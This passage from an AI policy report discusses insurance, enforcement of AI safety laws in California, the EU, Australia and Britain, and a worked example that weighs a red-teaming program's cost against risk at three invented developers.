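Partial insurance solves only part of the problem. If insurers sold the $50 million developer only $500 million of cover, its assets and the policy would total $550 million. The precaution would then save the developer and its insurer $550,000 together, still far less than $2 million. Partial insurance would work for smaller harms, such as a fraud that costs $200 million, and would pay some victims who would otherwise get nothing.

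In the American nuclear industry, if the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's insurance, every reactor operator must contribute to a common fund. A similar fund for frontier developers would give each of them a reason to complain about a careless rival. However, rich developers might use their influence over the fund to keep new firms out, so a public body should decide who can join.

A law could require developers to have insurance before releasing a model above a certain level of danger. Insurers would then decide which small developers could operate, and they might refuse all of them because they lack data. It would therefore be better to use insurance to supplement inspection, at least until insurers have enough incidents to learn from.

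### Australia's private right of action

Goel reports that Australians will be able to sue a provider themselves, individually or as a group, if its breach of the digital duty causes them loss or damage. According to Information Age, the government accepted this right to get the bill through the Senate with the Greens' support. Previously, people had to rely on laws such as negligence and consumer protection, or complain to the eSafety Commissioner.

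The private right to sue should make companies more likely to pay for a breach. Information Age describes the Commissioner as short of resources and enforcement powers, while private claimants bring their own lawyers. SB 53 has no equivalent right, since only California's Attorney General can seek its civil penalties.

Like other lawsuits, private claims can't address near misses, and they do little about firms that can't pay damages, because lawyers who run group claims will choose defendants that can. The largest platforms will probably face most of the lawsuits. Several courts may also interpret the same vague phrase before the Commissioner has explained it. A legislature could let private claimants sue immediately for breaches of the minimum duties but make them wait for the regulator's guidance before suing under the flexible standard.

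The Australian right is untested in practice because the duty does not take effect for a year, according to Daily Maverick. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, WPXI reports.

### Enforcement to December 2026

Section 47C of Australia's Sex Discrimination Act has applied since December 2022, and the Australian Human Rights Commission has been able to enforce it since December 2023. The Commission can open an inquiry if it reasonably suspects a breach, issue a compliance notice and ask a court to enforce the notice. The breach itself carries no fine, and in 2025 the Commission recommended adding one. No court appears to have ruled on how much more the section requires of a large employer than of a small one, so a drafter who copies its wording for AI would have guidance but no precedents to work from.

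Ofcom has fined firms under the Online Safety Act, but the early cases did little to test the act against large companies. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000, plus daily penalties, for not answering requests for information. In November it fined Itai Tech £50,000 for lacking age checks on its site for making fake nude images. In December it fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million, also over age checks. That fine, the largest of the three, was less than 6% of the £18 million fixed maximum.

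In each case Ofcom could point to a provider's failure to answer it or to check users' ages, so it did not have to decide what was proportionate to the provider's "size and capacity". In January 2026 it began investigating a much larger company, X, after people used X's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people. Ofcom has also fined more pornography companies since the three fines of 2025.

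The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. There is no clear evidence that it had fined any provider by December, but four months is too short to complete a contested investigation.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and there is also no clear evidence of a penalty under it, despite the public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The act exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state's first anonymized summary of them is not due until 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers are complying or the state is failing to detect breaches.

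## Worked example: judging one precaution at three developers

The three developers in this example are invented, and so are the figures for the danger and the precaution.

| Invented developer | Annual revenue | Training compute | How people get the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60bn | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | A sells access over the internet |
| B | $400m | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | B sells access over the internet |
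| C | $20m | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | C publishes the weights |

C also has $150 million from investors. At the rental price DeepSeek gave for its V3 model, a training run of C's size would cost about $50 million, so a firm like C could exist.

The danger is that an unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in property damage. The probability is 2% a year at each developer. In an annual program, staff and outside experts would try to provoke such attacks, and engineers would retrain the model whenever an attempt succeeds. The program would cost $8 million a year and lower the probability to 1.5%. It would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year.

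### What such a program might really cost

Published estimates cover only parts of a program like this. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the evaluations, documentation and quality management that a European Parliament draft of the AI Act would have required. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The policy group interviewed experts at AI companies and evaluators, then calculated the cost from salaries and fees. It assumed, for instance, that a developer would add five people for at least three months at San Francisco salaries and pay outside experts $3,000 a day. It also assumed that a model trained with 10^26 operations would have a 90% chance of failing its first outside evaluation and needing a second.

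These costs were between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in each model, and The Future Society called them negligible. But it counted the full price of buying the chips in that investment, which makes the percentages small. It put the investment in a 10^24 model at €61 million, while DeepSeek's final training run used about three times as much computing and would have cost $5.6 million with rented chips. Compliance would cost roughly a sixth of that rental price. The estimate also leaves out the testing that developers already did voluntarily, and it predates the final Act. The invented $8 million is about five times The Future Society's highest total, so it implies a much bigger program or several models a year.

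Reliable price estimates for full outside audits are hard to find, partly because hardly anyone has done one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The price of one of today's assessments would therefore probably understate the cost of a full audit. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists extra cost among the drawbacks of having an outsider check whether a developer follows its own framework.

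The cost of security is even harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The delay must have cost much less than a month of that spending, since most of the computers could do other work. Staff costs are easier to estimate. If each of the roughly 150 engineers Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy costs $400,000 a year, the move costs about $60 million a year.

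Estimates of what it costs to comply with a law are no firmer. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, published by the American think tank AEI, calls them "notoriously unreliable". *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, a version of the article on the forum LessWrong, reports the results of asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that two existing rules would take. Their figures were consistently much higher than the official ones. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what a firm will spend, but nobody can check a developer's claim of $8 million against a normal price, so the developer has to produce the salaries, contracts and computing bills behind it.

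### Weighing the cost against the risk

Under the Hand formula, which weighs a precaution's cost against its expected benefit, none of the three developers has to run the program, because its $8 million cost exceeds its $5 million benefit.

Under a gross disproportion test with a factor of three, they all do, because the limit is $15 million. The factor is illustrative, but HSE's guide to cost-benefit analysis records similar rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. Any factor above 1.6 gives the same answer here.

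Neither calculation includes the developer's revenue, so A, B and C get the same result under each.

The developers could still dispute the $8 million. HSE's checklist subtracts whatever a safety measure saves the firm, and an AI developer might save a good deal. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in its prospectus, that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". If the program cut a developer's expected spending on such work by $4 million a year, its net cost would be $4 million, and even the plain balance would require it.

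### Counting the developers' means

The program would cost A 0.013% of its revenue, B 2% and C 40%. A earns $8 million in about 70 minutes.

No statute discussed so far specifies what percentage is too much. A regulator applying a duty like section 47C of Australia's Sex Discrimination Act would almost certainly expect the program from A and could reasonably expect it from B, for which 2% is a real but not crippling expense. C has a serious argument against running the program, but that argument is weaker once the regulator considers the $150 million C has raised, about 5% of which would cover the program. C chose to spend about $50 million of its investors' money on training, and it would have to explain why it couldn't have kept back $8 million for safety.

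Suppose C had no such reserve. Under the approach of Britain's and Australia's workplace regulators, its lack of money still wouldn't count, and it couldn't publish the model. If a standard instead took a developer's resources into account without further conditions, C might lawfully publish its model with less protection than A's, even though the two models are equally dangerous.

### What California and the EU would require

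Suppose that all three offer their models in both California and the European Union.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A | Framework, risk assessments and all other duties of a large frontier developer | Every provider's duties, plus those for systemic risk |
| B | Short transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same as A |
| C | Nothing | The same as A, with simpler paperwork, unless C shows that its model poses no systemic risk |

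C is above the EU's compute threshold but below SB 53's, which is ten times as high. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53's threshold matches the one in a since-rescinded Biden-era executive order. A developer of C's size could easily assume that it is too small for either law to apply.

SB 53 wouldn't require even A to run the program. In AGORA's copy of the text, its definition of catastrophic risk covers property damage of "more than" $1 billion, and the harm in the example is exactly $1 billion. If the damage were any higher, A would have to assess the risk, but it would have to run the program only if it had committed to one in its own framework.

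B came close to having much heavier duties. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to the bill to address opposition. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which would have made B a large developer. Its maximum penalty was $10 million, more than the program costs, compared with $1 million in the final act.

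California's two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, have become law, but neither requires a developer to be audited, according to a forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state may go further. On 18 November it published recommendations for legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These are proposals, so A's duties haven't changed yet.

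The EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks comes much closer to covering the program itself. All three developers would have to test for the danger. The Act sets no disproportion factor, though, so the Commission would have to decide whether a developer that left the probability at 2% had mitigated the risk enough. C's best defence would be that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, and that defence doesn't depend on its revenue. Publishing the weights wouldn't help C, because the exemption for open models doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

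### Changing the inputs

Suppose the attack would cause ten times as much damage, or $10 billion. The program would then prevent $50 million of expected loss a year, and even the plain balance would require all three developers to run it, by a wide margin. It would still cost 40% of C's revenue, so C could make the same argument as before under a standard that considers a developer's means, although a court would presumably be less receptive to it. The harm would also fall within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so A would have to assess it, but B's and C's duties under that act would stay the same.

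Suppose C's model is much worse at hacking, and the program would lower the probability from 0.2% to 0.15%. The expected benefit at C falls to $500,000. The program costs 16 times that, which is too much even under a factor of ten, so C may omit it because its model is less dangerous. A and B must still run the program under the factor of three.

But C's weights may circulate for years after it publishes them. If a single payment of $8 million before release lowered the risk by the same amount for five years, the cost would be 3.2 times the $2.5 million benefit, just over the limit. HSE warns in its checklist that the inputs to these calculations can be out by a factor of three or more. Unless the firm has used cautious figures throughout, HSE doesn't treat a cost just over the limit, like C's, as compelling evidence that a measure isn't reasonably practicable.

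C might also argue that the program does nothing, because anyone can strip the safety training out of published weights for a few hundred dollars. That may be true, in which case the assessor should ask about the different precaution of keeping the weights private and selling access to the model, as A and B do.

Suppose that $6 million of the $8 million goes on building the tests, and the other $2 million on running them and repairing the model. If the three developers build the tests together and split that cost equally, each pays $4 million in total. Under the plain balance, all three must now run the program, and C's cost falls to 20% of its revenue.

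Splitting the cost of the tests by revenue would help C more, since C would pay only about $2,000. But A would pay nearly all of the $6 million, bringing its total to just under $8 million. On a plain balance of cost against expected loss, A could then refuse, and the arrangement would fail. A court should instead compare the developers' combined spending of $12 million with the $15 million of expected loss it would prevent.

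AI tools could also lower the program's cost. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that they will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. If they brought the cost below $5 million at each developer, none could justify refusing the program on a plain balance of costs and benefits, and a proportionality claim made before the tools existed would be out of date.

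Suppose the program also delays a new model's release by a month, which costs A $400 million in sales, B $5 million and C $500,000. If all the lost sales count as a cost, the program costs A $408 million, B $13 million and C $8.5 million. Under the factor of three, B and C must run it, but A doesn't have to.

A's regulator could partly answer this with HSE's checklist. If a safety measure only defers production, as when oil stays in the field during work on the platform, the firm can count the interest on the delayed income but not the income itself. At 5% a year, a month's interest on $400 million is about $1.7 million. A's cost would then be $9.7 million, and A would have to run the program. A could fairly reply that a model, unlike oil, goes out of date, so a month lost at the start of its life isn't recovered at the end. If the law counted only A's spending and the benefits that users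 lose, A would escape the duty only by showing that a month's wait costs users more than $7 million, which it might well do because its product is so popular.

The table shows who must run the program in each case.

| Case | Plain balance | Factor of three | If means also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Nobody | A, B and C | A and probably B; C is arguable |
| Harm of $10bn | A, B and C | A, B and C | C's argument is weaker |
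| Smaller risk at C | Nobody | A and B | C has two arguments |
| Tests shared equally | A, B and C | A, B and C | C's bill is 20% of revenue |
| Month's delay, all lost sales counted | Nobody | B and C | A can pay but may still call the cost excessive |

### Questions for each developer

An assessor could start with the same questions at all three:

- Who estimated the probability of harm with and without the precaution, when, and from what tests?
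- Which of the claimed costs would disappear if the firm dropped the precaution, and what would the precaution save?
- Does the conclusion survive if the probability is three times as high as the firm thinks?
- Which cheaper versions did the firm consider, and how much protection would each have given up?

At A, most of the argument will be about delay. The assessor should ask how many of the customers counted as lost would have bought a month later, and whether vetted customers could have had the model in the meantime. A should also explain the budget it set for the team doing the work.

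B's revenue is close to California's $500 million threshold, so the assessor should ask how B calculates its revenue and what it plans to do once it passes the threshold. If B intends to start the program then, it evidently believes the program is practicable.

C needs to disclose how much money it has raised and how much of that it set aside for safety before it began training. Because it can't take the weights back after release, it also needs to explain what other people could do to the model once they have them. It should be able to show that it finished its tests before release.

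### Signs of a weak claim

If a developer says a precaution was disproportionate but has no written estimate of its costs and benefits from before the decision, it probably never compared them. HSE accepts a simple comparison for many decisions and expects more rigour where the consequences are severe. The presumption under British law is that the firm takes the measure, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, so the lack of a written estimate counts against the firm.

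A firm can't show whether a precaution is proportionate by saying only that it would cost $8 million a year. It also has to give the $5 million of expected loss and whatever the precaution would save on repairs. A large firm can make the same mistake with a bigger figure by adding up its costs across every product. If A had twelve models that each needed an $8 million program, it might complain of a $96 million burden. ORR, which regulates Britain's railways, tells firms to judge each activity separately, even if they have many similar pieces of equipment. By that approach, A would have to judge each program against the danger of the model it covers.

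An assessor should also check whose budget the firm is comparing the cost with. If A trains its model in a subsidiary with $30 million to spend, the program costs 27% of the subsidiary's budget but only 0.013% of the group's revenue.

Finally, a firm may call a precaution "not practicable" when a rival already takes it. By March 2025 twelve AI developers had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so B, with $400 million in revenue, could hardly claim that it can't write one. A published policy is weaker evidence that the precautions it describes are practicable, because the rival may not be carrying them out. The assessor should look for test reports or ask the rival's regulator. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* points inspectors to what firms did in comparable cases. B may show that its rival relies on equipment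 or specialists that B can't get. If B can get them but would rather not pay, its objection is about cost, and it has to give the figures.
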